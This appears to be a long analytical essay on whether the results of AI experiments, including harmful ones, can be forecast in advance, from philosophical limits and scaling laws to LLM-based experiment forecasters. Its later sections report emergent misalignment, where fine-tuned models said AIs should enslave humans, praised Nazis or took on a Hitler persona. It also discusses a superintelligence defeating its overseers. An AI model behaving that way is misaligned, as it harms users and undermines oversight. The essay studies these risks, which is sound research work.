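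The future in this example is knowable. If the predictor always prints 0 when it can't find a solution, everyone can work out that the voter will choose 1. The predictor can compute this too, but printing the answer would make it false. According to Syrakos, the paradox shows only that nobody can make a prediction while acting so as to disprove it. An outsider who keeps the forecast in a sealed envelope can still predict the vote correctly.

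The physicist David Wolpert generalized limits of this kind in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008). His "inference devices" cover anything that observes, predicts or remembers. Setting up a device fixes the question and the data, and the device then outputs yes or no. A device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some set-up guarantees a correct output on whether it has that value.

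No device can infer everything, because none can correctly answer the question "Will you answer no?" The same kind of contradiction rules out a program that can tell whether any given program will halt. Wolpert also showed that two devices cannot both infer each other's answers if people can set them up independently. If someone asks device A, "Will B answer yes?" and device B, "Will A answer no?", A is right only if it gives the same answer as B, and B is right only if it gives the opposite answer from A, so they can't both be right.

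These results hold whatever the laws of physics are and however fast the devices run. They rule out a predictor that never errs on any question, including questions about itself. They don't estimate how often a predictor will be wrong on ordinary questions, and they don't show that a screener can't predict the outcome of the student's experiment. The student's model never receives the screener's verdict as input, so it can't respond to the verdict by making it false.

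The people around an experiment can see the screener's verdict and respond to it. McDonough argues that Marx helped to defeat his own forecast, because capitalists could read about the weaknesses of capitalism and correct them. An applicant can likewise rewrite a refused proposal until it passes. Wolpert's second result implies that an applicant and a screen cannot both perfectly predict each other's next answer. A screener can limit how much applicants adapt to its verdicts by approving only the exact experiment described and treating any revision as a new case. Self-prediction becomes a more direct problem if a company uses the same AI model to carry out and screen its research, because the model would then have to forecast its own future results, which Popper said no predictor could do.

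### Inventing the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed the point about knowledge differently in *After Virtue* (1981), arguing that predicting an invention in detail amounts to making it. He illustrates this with an example he credits to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains what a rim, a hub and spokes would be, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so its invention is no longer a future event.

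MacIntyre restricts this to radically new concepts. He argues that Jules Verne's flying machines are not a counterexample, because anyone who knows what a bird and a machine are can combine the two ideas. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, a summary of the book's argument, lists radical innovation as one of four sources of systematic unpredictability in human affairs. Another is that people cannot predict some of their own future actions, which makes the actions of groups unpredictable too. A third is that social life resembles a game in which each player's best move depends on the other players' moves.

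The wheel argument is sound, but it applies to very little of what a screener reads. A result such as "the model solves eight per cent more problems" uses only concepts that the student already has. If a proposal contains a new concept, the proposer has already invented it and written it down, so the screener is like the friend who has just heard what a wheel is. Both may still fail to foresee a radically new idea that comes up during the work.

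The argument also implies that screening can itself create an information hazard. If a screener works out in detail the dangerous method that a project would discover, the screener has already discovered it, and refusing the project no longer prevents the discovery. A careful screener would therefore stop at a general description whenever that is enough for a verdict, and would limit who can read the screening file.

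### Forecasts that the arguments leave standing

Neither argument rules out assigning probabilities to future discoveries. A mathematician can say today that Goldbach's conjecture has a 20 per cent chance of being proved within five years, without having a proof or even believing the conjecture is true. A screener can likewise give a 30 per cent chance that fine-tuning will make a model more deceptive without knowing that it will. Popper's remark applies only to someone who already has the result and good enough reasons to count as knowing it. A screener in that position has enough information for a verdict, so it doesn't matter that the discovery came earlier than planned.

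For the same reason, people can set a target and estimate when somebody will reach it without knowing what discoveries that will take. For example, a proof of Goldbach's conjecture may need mathematics that nobody has thought of, but the conjecture is easy to state and a proof would be easy to recognise as an answer to it. The accuracy of such estimates has to be judged from the record of past forecasts.

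The wheel was unpredictable only to people who did not have it. A visitor from a society with wheels could have watched the two Stone Age speakers and predicted, without contradiction, that their descendants would invent one. Rummens and Cuypers similarly distinguish an observer outside a deterministic universe, who could in principle predict everything in it, from a predictor inside it, who could not. Human screeners are inside the universe, but they can be outside the project they are screening. A company that has already run an experiment in secret can predict what a university will find when it repeats the experiment. A screening body that receives confidential results from many laboratories would have some of this advantage over any single applicant.

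Finally, people can predict that research will produce a certain kind of result. The Stone Age speaker could have said, "Within ten years someone will find a way for one person to move a load that now takes six." That describes what the invention will do without saying what it is. Mises Wire mentions that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set. Screeners often need to predict only what a result will do. A screener who expects a project to produce an easy way of making models ignore their safety training doesn't need to know the exact words of the prompt.

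Such predictions can become too vague to be useful. In *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be* (Ćirković and Walker, 2021), one of the two philosophers recalls telling a class that he could correctly predict a hundred coin flips in a row, which he did by predicting each time that the coin would land on heads or tails. A screener who predicts that a project "may have harmful applications" has done much the same. Useful forecasts are more specific than this but less specific than the full design of the wheel, and logic alone doesn't settle how precise they can be.

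### Processes with no shortcut

Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without following it there. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s, and at length in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), that many processes allow no such shortcut, a property he called computational irreducibility. The quickest way to learn the state of an irreducible process after a million steps is to carry out about a million steps of computation.

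His best-known example is Rule 30, a pattern of black and white cells. It starts with one black cell in a white row, and each new row is determined by the one above. A new cell is black if the cell above and to its left is black, or if at least one of the cells directly above and above to the right is black, but not both. The rule is fixed and involves no randomness, yet the column running down from the starting cell, which begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, looks as random as a series of coin flips.

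A very similar rule, Rule 90, does have a shortcut. It makes a cell black if exactly one of the cell's two upper neighbours was black. A short calculation on the binary digits of a cell's position gives its colour, even in the millionth row. Nobody could tell from the wording of the two rules which one is easy to predict.

The irreducibility of Rule 30 is a conjecture. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize to anyone who could settle whether computing a cell in the middle column takes work that grows in proportion to its row number. He also believes that almost every process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple is irreducible, but this broad hypothesis about nature is unproven. Nobody has found a shortcut for predicting a neural network's behaviour, but one may still exist.

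Even when the only way to find an exact result is to run the process, some facts about the result may be predictable in advance. Rule 30's pattern spreads by one cell on each side at every step, so after a million steps it is 2,000,001 cells wide. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Similarly, a screener who needs to know only whether a fine-tuned model will deceive users more often than before may not need to predict the model's billions of internal numbers, which nobody can calculate without training it.

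Irreducibility is therefore a reason to ask for a trial run when the screener needs an exact answer. It also means that a screener can't reasonably forbid every run until a theorist has found a formula. But it doesn't justify rejecting a proposal as unpredictable before anyone has looked for regularities at the level where the harm would occur.

### Small errors that grow

A process can also be unpredictable because nobody can measure its starting point accurately enough. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points lead to very different outcomes. Popper used this in *The Open Universe* to argue against Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future from the present positions and velocities of all particles. According to the biologist John Maynard Smith's review in the London Review of Books, Popper asked how accurately this intelligence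 would have to know the present to predict the future with a given accuracy. Popper thought the question unanswerable, because a vanishingly small difference at the start can produce an indefinitely large one later.

For many chaotic systems the question does have an approximate answer. Call the initial error δ₀, and suppose that it grows exponentially at a rate λ (known as the Lyapunov exponent), so that after a time t it is about δ₀ × e^(λt). If a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, then the prediction horizon, the time for which the forecast remains useful, is

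T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

Suppose, for illustration, that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. Suppose also that the initial temperatures are accurate to 0.1 °C and the forecast is useless once it is off by 3.2 °C. The error can then grow 32-fold, which is five doublings, so the horizon is ten days. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would allow about ten more doublings and extend the horizon to about 30 days. A useful forecast for 60 days ahead would need initial temperatures accurate to about three billionths of a degree.

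The formula shows why forecasters can extend their range and why each extension is so much harder than the last. But it limits only forecasts of particular states. For example, we can predict that Paris will be warmer in July than in January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next summer.

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and two runs with different random choices end with different internal numbers. This matters for safety only if the harmful behaviour varies too. A screener could ask the student to repeat a small version of the experiment several times with different random choices. If the rate of harmful behaviour hardly changes, the randomness is no obstacle to a forecast. If the rate varies widely, the screener should forecast a range and give most attention to its dangerous end.

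Predictions about what strangers will do with a published method become less reliable with time, but a screener cannot calculate when they become worthless. One reader's chance encounter with a paper might decide whether a crime takes place. Nobody has measured how fast such small differences grow in society, and the formula gives no horizon without that rate.

### Outcomes missing from the list

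In all these cases the forecaster knows the possible outcomes, such as rain or no rain, or a black or white cell. Decision theorists use "unawareness" for a different problem, in which the forecaster never thought of the outcome that occurs.

Suppose a screener forecasts the most serious side effect of the student's fine-tuning. The screener gives a 60 per cent chance to no side effect, 30 per cent to code with more security holes, and 10 per cent to clumsier conversation. The screener may have weighed these possibilities carefully, but they add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no probability for any other outcome, such as the model giving harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code. Further measurement of the three listed outcomes could not have revealed the omission.

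The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 for revising probabilities when a new possibility comes to light. The probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion to make room for it. If our screener learns of the harmful advice and gives it 20 per cent, the other figures become 48, 24 and 8 per cent. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't determine what probability the new possibility should get, and it can't help until somebody has thought of that possibility.

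The screener could add "something else" to the list from the start. This prevents false certainty, and the screener can use past surprises as a guide to its probability. But nobody can estimate how harmful "something else" would be or design a test for it. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine the theories that later replaced their own, and that we have little reason to think we are different. If that is right, a screener of ambitious research should never give "something else" a probability of zero.

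MacIntyre's wheel is an extreme case of unawareness, because nobody alive could have listed that outcome. Most cases are less extreme. The missing possibility may be familiar to a specialist in another field, or may appear in a paper that the screener hasn't read. Screeners can therefore do something about unawareness, which they can't do about a theorem. They can consult people with different knowledge, keep a record of past surprises and refer proposals that depart far from earlier work. They can also favour safeguards that don't depend on a complete list of possible outcomes, such as running the model without a network connection.

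### Agents smarter than the forecaster

Some people think advanced AI will be unpredictable because it will be more intelligent than the people trying to predict it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that once we create intelligence greater than our own, our old ways of predicting the future will fail. He had encountered this problem as a novelist, because a writer can't describe in convincing detail what a character much cleverer than the writer would think of.

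Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, turned the idea into a short proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

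The proof is about predicting all of a superintelligent program's decisions. A person who can't do that may still predict most of them, or the few that matter. For example, anyone could predict the program's answer if it had to add 2 and 2 and its goal were to answer correctly. The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could make it themselves. But someone with a copy of a chess program can predict its moves by running the copy, and still play chess poorly without it. Predicting the moves this way takes as much computing as the program itself, which connects the problem with irreducibility.

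Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in essays from 2008 that a belief that someone is intelligent is a belief about where their actions will lead, and that it can be well founded even when the actions themselves are a surprise. His example is a beginner playing chess against Garry Kasparov, a former world champion. The beginner cannot predict Kasparov's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as he does, but can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Yudkowsky then replaces Kasparov with an opponent who picks moves at random, with exactly the probabilities that the beginner would assign to Kasparov's moves. The beginner is just as uncertain about each move, but no longer has any reason to expect the opponent to win.

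This answers the claim that smarter agents are unpredictable in every respect, but it offers limited reassurance. The beginner can predict the result because everyone knows Kasparov wants to win. When an AI system's aims are uncertain, the screener doesn't know which result to expect. If its aims are known to conflict with those of its overseers, and it is much more capable than they are, the screener should expect it to get its way and cause harm. The screener should refuse such a project even if they can't describe how the harm would happen. "Nobody has explained how it would escape" is a weak argument for approval, since a beginner can't explain how Kasparov will win either.

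Ćirković and Walker extend the worry from intelligent agents to everything those agents can affect. In 1945 astronomers could forecast the 1986 return of Halley's Comet with great confidence. A 2020 forecast of the 2061 return covers the same length of time and uses better instruments, but they think it deserves less confidence because many countries and companies may be able to knock the comet off course by then. They imagine a Society for Thwarting Astronomical Predictions that would do this just to make the forecast wrong, much like the voter who always contradicts the forecast. They conclude that as technology spreads, more of the universe will come under intentional control and the universe will become harder to predict.

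Their claim is about a general tendency, but control often makes things more predictable. The temperature of a room with a thermostat is easier to predict than the temperature outside, and a train that follows a timetable is easier to predict than a wandering animal. In both cases, somebody wanted a regular result and could produce it. An AI system could be predictable in the same way if its designers had given it stable aims and the screener knew what they were. Experiments are needed to find out whether training gives a model such aims and whether anyone can tell beforehand which ones.

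## Can the result of an AI experiment be predicted before it is run?

Nobody can calculate the internal numbers of a large neural network without training it, but engineers routinely predict the finished network's training loss, which measures how badly it does the task it was trained on. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the training loss is the average over many tokens.

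### Loss follows a formula

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

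N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became, because no reader could guess every word of a text. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little data.

For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens takes about a hundred times the computing power. The penalties then shrink to 0.16 and 0.28, and the loss falls to 2.13. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 8 to about 12 per cent.

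To use such formulas, developers train several small models, fit the constants to the results and extrapolate to a larger one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Loss is an average over everything in the text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that performance averaged over many subjects also follows a smooth curve, but performance on a single task can improve steadily, level off, or get worse as models grow. A screener usually cares about a single task, such as finding security holes, and a loss of 2.13 doesn't directly show how well a model will do it.

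### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, gives three-digit addition as one example of a skill that improved abruptly as models grew. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got fewer than one sum in ten right, but the version with 175 billion got about 80 per cent right. There was no sign of the jump in the loss curve.

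Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in the same year and called them emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that an ability counted as emergent if models scored no better than chance up to a certain scale and far better beyond it. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If four successively larger models get each step right 50, 70, 90 and 99 per cent of the time, they complete the whole task about 0.1, 3, 35 and 90 per cent of the time, so the score jumps even though accuracy on each step rises steadily.

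Counting correct steps is useful to forecasters because it gives a warning long before whole tasks succeed. But someone who wants to break into a server needs the whole sequence to work, so the danger can still arrive quickly, even if this measure would have predicted it.

Later work supports neither side completely. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports studies that found sharp jumps even on smooth measures. It also describes an experiment on 34 models in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Because the change came at about the same point each time, anyone who had seen it in a few models could have predicted it in the next.

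The same review describes a view that a model stays at chance on a hard task until its loss falls below some threshold. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that loss corresponds closely to capability even when developers change a model's size or design, provided that the training text stays the same. A forecaster could use the formula to predict a planned model's loss, then look up what earlier models with that loss could do. This method cannot predict an ability that no model has yet shown, and it is unreliable when a proposal changes the training data, as many do.

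Attempts to predict a model's performance on single tasks have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing results and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment's set-up could completely alter the trend. More flexible methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trained a small network to forecast task scores from a model's losses on individual tokens, and across 66 tasks its forecasts beat those from the usual curve by 44 per cent on average.

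Some of the surprises may come from how people test models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions the argument that larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt, and that further training in following instructions adds to the effect. If so, a small trial without examples in the prompt could miss an ability the model has.

### Which of two ideas will work better?

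Scaling laws apply when a developer scales up an existing method. Most research proposals change the method, so the forecaster has to predict the result from a description of the new one.

Wen and colleagues collected pairs of ideas that one team had tested under the same conditions and reported in the same conference paper. The winner of each pair was the idea that did better on more of the tests. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict the winner, and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. On 1,585 pairs that included at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended, it picked the winner 77 per cent of the time.

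Twenty-five researchers in language processing also judged 45 pairs, with five specialists in the relevant topic judging each pair. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, which is no better than chance. The trained system got 29 right, or 64.4 per cent. Counting only the answers of the most accurate expert on each topic would have raised the human score to just 60 per cent. The experts spent about nine minutes on each answer, so a committee with a week might do better, and 45 pairs is a small sample. Still, most proposals today go to human reviewers, and this result gives little reason to trust their hunches about what will work.

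Published ideas are a doubtful test, because a model may pick up hints about them from other papers. Wen and colleagues therefore obtained 35 unpublished ideas, about half from an AI system and half from human researchers. Other researchers had already carried them out, taking an average of 103 hours on each. Comparing each idea with its baseline and leaving out ties gave 33 pairs, and the prediction system was right about 21 of them (63.6 per cent). Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

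The system might also have learned shortcuts, such as favouring complicated ideas. The researchers had an AI model suggest possible shortcuts and kept 289 that they could test. On pairs where a shortcut would have picked the wrong idea, accuracy averaged 68.5 per cent, so shortcuts explain some of the system's success but probably not most of it.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and a much smaller model, with eight billion parameters. After training, the model picked the winner 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without special training. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the winner in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. Wen and colleagues use a similar rule, so the roughly 50 per cent that their untrained models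 scored may be better than chance.

The 77.1 per cent comes from a test that is easier than predicting next year's results. The researchers divided the ideas into training and test sets within each period, so the model had already learned from other ideas of the same years. On leaderboards outside language processing, with papers from 2024 or later, no version of the model got more than about 49 per cent right, and GPT-5 got 46 per cent.

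A researcher whose proposal has been refused will want to know why, but the trained models can evidently be right fairly often without being able to explain their predictions. A version that had to give reasons before answering was right 71.35 per cent of the time. Another version, trained by a slightly different method, came to give superficial reasons, such as preferring an idea because it was "more recent" when neither description gave a date.

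### How large will the effect be?

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict an experiment's score, which shows how much difference a change makes as well as which version is better. The study started with working solutions to eight small machine-learning problems, such as recognising dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Three AI models proposed and carried out 288 changes, half intended to improve the score and half to make it worse while still looking like honest proposals. Five models then read the existing code, its score and the exact change, and predicted the new score.

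The researchers dropped 19 ideas with failed runs or unusable predictions, then compared predicted and real changes for the remaining 269. To combine results from different problems, they measured each change in units of σ, the standard deviation of the real changes on that problem. R² measures how closely predictions and results follow a straight line, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect fit. The table's last column is calculated from the R² and average prediction columns.

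| Forecaster | R² | Direction right | Average prediction for a real change of 1σ | Average real change for a prediction of 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61σ | about 0.8σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57σ | about 0.7σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56σ | about 0.7σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25σ | about 0.7σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21σ | about 0.6σ |

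The best model could usually tell whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results. Its R² ranged from 0.94 on spotting abusive comments to 0.39 on dog breeds. Some predictions were far off. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to make the dog-breed program worse, it proposed a tenfold increase in a setting that keeps a model's internal numbers small. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would worsen by 1.29σ, but it improved by 1.00σ.

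Bansal and colleagues stress that every model underestimates large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average. The last column shows that when Opus 5.5 predicts a change of 1σ, the real change averages only about 0.8σ. Its forecasts are therefore already slightly too large, so a screener could not correct the underestimates by multiplying every forecast by 1.6 or so. Opus 5.5 still underestimates the largest changes because they include many that it could not have predicted. Any forecaster with incomplete information has this problem, even an honest one.

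This error matters more to a screener than to the researchers who build these forecasters. A researcher choosing which experiments to run wants a good idea from near the top of the ranked list and loses little if the forecast underestimates its effect. But a screener is looking for the rare proposal whose effect is much larger than it appears, and the forecasts are least accurate for those proposals.

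If Opus 5.5's prediction errors follow a bell curve, a screener who refers every proposal with a predicted gain of 2σ or more would catch only about one in ten of the proposals that really produce a gain of 2σ. To catch nine in ten, the screener would have to refer every proposal with a predicted gain above roughly 0.4σ, which on the same assumption is about three in ten of all proposals. The real figures would differ, because most changes in the study had very small effects and a few had very large ones, but a screener who wants to catch surprises would still have to refer many proposals that look ordinary.

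### How much is noise?

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they can't tell how much of the remaining error came from the random choices in training, which no forecaster can predict.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how much random variation in scores limits prediction. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four AI research tasks, given the earlier experiments in the same project and their scores. They also repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each to see how much the scores varied between runs. On their scale, predicting that each experiment will repeat the project's last score gives an average error of 0.61, and even an ideal forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models' error is about halfway between these two figures, so better forecasters could in principle avoid much of the error that remains.

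### Learning from earlier experiments

Extra information seems to help a forecaster more than extra thought. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,653 records of experiments in nine settings, from training small language models to making a finished model run faster. The experiments used about 172,000 hours on H100 chips. Claude Opus 5 read a description of the setting and a proposed change, and predicted the gain from that change.

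The researchers scored the forecaster by rank correlation, which is 1 if it puts the changes in exactly the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than random. The average score over five settings was 0.51 without any records and 0.77 with records of other experiments in the same setting. In one of these settings, the researchers tried 13 models, and the weakest model with records (0.64) scored higher than the strongest without them (0.62). Letting Opus 5 reason for much longer without records barely improved its score.

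Records from other settings also helped, though less. In five settings where researchers trained small language models from scratch, these records raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. But they can mislead. One of these settings, Nanochat, already used Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and one proposed change was a variant of Muon. A simple statistical method that copies the results of the most similar past experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte (another measure of loss), because similar changes had mostly helped in the other settings. The change actually made the loss worse by 0.036. Opus 5, with no records, had predicted that it would get worse by 0.035.

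The language model accounted for what was different about Nanochat, while the statistical method only counted similar cases. Human reviewers can make the same mistake as the statistical method. Before approving a fine-tuning proposal because five similar ones were harmless, a reviewer should check that those five started from a similar model.

These results strengthen the case for a screening body that collects results from many laboratories, including unpublished failed experiments. Wang and colleagues estimate that predicting 16 experiments costs about $6, whereas running a typical one costs about $127. They warn that the method is dual-use, since better predictions could speed up work on capabilities as easily as work on safety. If the screening body's archive were stolen, it would also help the thief find the most powerful proposals.

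### Starting the run and watching it

A screener who can't judge an experiment from its description could let it begin and stop it if it goes wrong. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested how well forecasters could predict the rest of a training run from its start. The forecasters saw the first 20 per cent of each of 682 real runs, along with the settings and some of the code.

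The best language models predicted smooth loss curves with about two thirds less error than a forecast that assumes the loss stays where it is. They did much worse at predicting scores in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error and the scores jump around.

The models could also anticipate some effects that had not yet begun. The researchers trained 72 small models, and in half of them a change to the code froze part of the network after the visible period had ended. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and picked the better run in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would add 0.098 to the loss, and the actual increase was 0.116. This is good evidence that the forecasting models do more than extend curves.

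To test whether failures can be predicted, Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 training runs that later failed with 200 similar healthy ones. Shown a failing run and a healthy one shortly before the failure, the best language models could pick the failing one about three times in four. When the alarm was allowed to stop one healthy run in five by mistake, the best general method caught only 41 per cent of failures. A failure here means that training broke down, which is easier to define than danger. If nobody can reliably predict even that from a run's own measurements, a screener shouldn't let a risky experiment start on the assumption that there will be a warning.

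*MLE-World* (2026) found a related weakness in a model trained to predict what happens when a machine-learning program runs. The model did worst at predicting which programs would run out of time. A one-line difference in code can also cause a completely different error, so similar programs are a poor guide to failure.

### Questions that nobody asked

All these forecasters are told which test the researchers will use, and they predict a score on it or which of two methods will score higher. But the most worrying results in AI research have often concerned questions that were not in the proposal. A forecast of the student's programming score, for instance, would not reveal emergent misalignment.

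The experiments are also modest in size and originality. Bansal and colleagues asked for single changes to small programs that finish within 15 minutes. Most of the models in the study by Wang and colleagues have fewer than 200 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading system. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model check the originality of the AI-designed solutions in their main experiment. None of the 540 solutions contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs or any of the human experts' solutions. Forecasters have therefore had almost no chance to show whether they can predict the results of a really new idea.

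Even a correct prediction of which of two jailbreaks works better, as in the example from Wen and colleagues, does not tell a screener how dangerous either one is. One could work better than the other even if both fail almost every time, or if both defeat every safeguard on the market. A screener would need to predict how often the new method will succeed against a particular model, which is closer to what Bansal and colleagues tested, and then decide what success rate is too dangerous to allow.

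Despite these limits, a screener can already use the forecasters to get an inexpensive first prediction on a precise question about a familiar kind of experiment, and that prediction may well be better than an expert's. But people have to supply the questions, including the ones about harm. A forecaster's good record on benchmark scores doesn't show that it can predict whether training will make a model deceive its users. Researchers have to test that ability separately.

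## Can harmful behaviour be predicted before a model is trained?

The discovery of emergent misalignment accidentally tested whether researchers can foresee what training will do to a model. In work published in February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on 6,000 examples in which a user, seemingly a beginner, asks for simple Python code and receives code with a security hole that the reply doesn't mention. A reviewer who read these examples would probably have predicted, correctly, that the model would write insecure code.

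The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Evans (2025), one of the team, reports in *Emergent Misalignment* that the model sometimes said AIs should enslave humans, expressed admiration for Nazis, or gave dangerous advice without a warning. It still refused most openly harmful requests, so the training had not just switched off its safeguards. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known misalignment rate of 20 per cent came from eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

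### Did anybody expect it?

The team also asked people to predict the result without telling them what it was, and the respondents did not expect it, according to the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The survey was small, but Evans also knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted the effect. This looks like a case of unawareness, because few people would have listed Nazi sympathies among the possible outcomes of training a model on a coding dataset.

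An explanation came later. A language model is trained on text by many kinds of people and can imitate them. An honest assistant would be unlikely to hide a security hole in a beginner's program, but a malicious one might, so each training step on such code makes the model's assistant character slightly more malicious. The dataset contains no examples of good behaviour to counteract this. Evans concedes that the explanation is incomplete, because neural networks can also learn very specific habits without changing in other ways.

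Explaining a result afterwards is easy, so a better test of an explanation is whether it predicts anything new. Qureshi (2026) describes an experiment in which Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the team had kept politics out of the data. A reviewer who checked each fact for harmful content would have approved all 90, but someone who thought of training as choosing a character could have predicted the result.

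### When does it happen?

Training on insecure code doesn't make every model misaligned, so a screener who generalised from the 2025 result would also have been wrong. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models, training each open model twice with different random choices. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Three of the open models became misaligned once, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so both times. Those two each have more than 200 billion parameters, and Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand why hiding a security hole from a beginner is wrong. But size accounted for only 45 per cent of the variation in how severe the effect was, so a screener can't rely on it alone.

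The subject of the data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they trained became misaligned, perhaps partly because many of their test questions were about safety and harm. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced misalignment in GPT-4o with wrong advice on eight subjects, including car maintenance and mathematics. When they mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but with code, it appeared only when 75 per cent of the examples were bad.

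The models in the replication usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in other ways. On average, they had acquired 93 per cent of the skill by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid this misalignment by stopping training early, but the evidence is mixed. Evans had reported that the difference between models trained on secure and insecure code appears very early and grows gradually. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in one of the replication's models, stopping early only suppressed the misalignment. When models were trained on medical advice, none learned 90 per cent of the task before misalignment appeared.

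Even small details of the data can change the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that much of this effect came from a difference in the length of the replies. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models became susceptible to misalignment again. The result also depends on the test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that two models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. A prediction therefore has to specify the model, the data and the kind of failure.

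### Alignment forecasting

Chen and colleagues ask forecasters to make this kind of prediction as a probability. They give the forecasters 100 of the training examples, ten sample test questions, how often the model already shows the failure, and the rule for what counts as a significant increase.

To test whether the failure had increased, the researchers asked the model each of their 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times before training and 20 times after, and counted how often it picked the one misaligned answer. They required a question-by-question statistical comparison to show that the rise was unlikely to be chance. But with so many answers, a rise of half a percentage point can pass that test, and even harmless training shifts a model's answers a little.

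The researchers therefore also fine-tuned each model on six harmless datasets, on subjects such as astronomy and law. The average change in the failure rate across these six is μ, and its standard deviation is σ. A dataset counts as harmful only if it raises the rate by more than

τ = μ + Kσ.

They chose K separately for each model so that no more than about 5 per cent of harmless cases would count as harmful. Suppose that harmless training raises a model's rate of flattery by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that K is 2. The threshold is then 1 percentage point. A dataset that raises the rate from 8 to 8.7 per cent doesn't count as harmful, but one that raises it to 12 per cent does if it also passes the statistical comparison.

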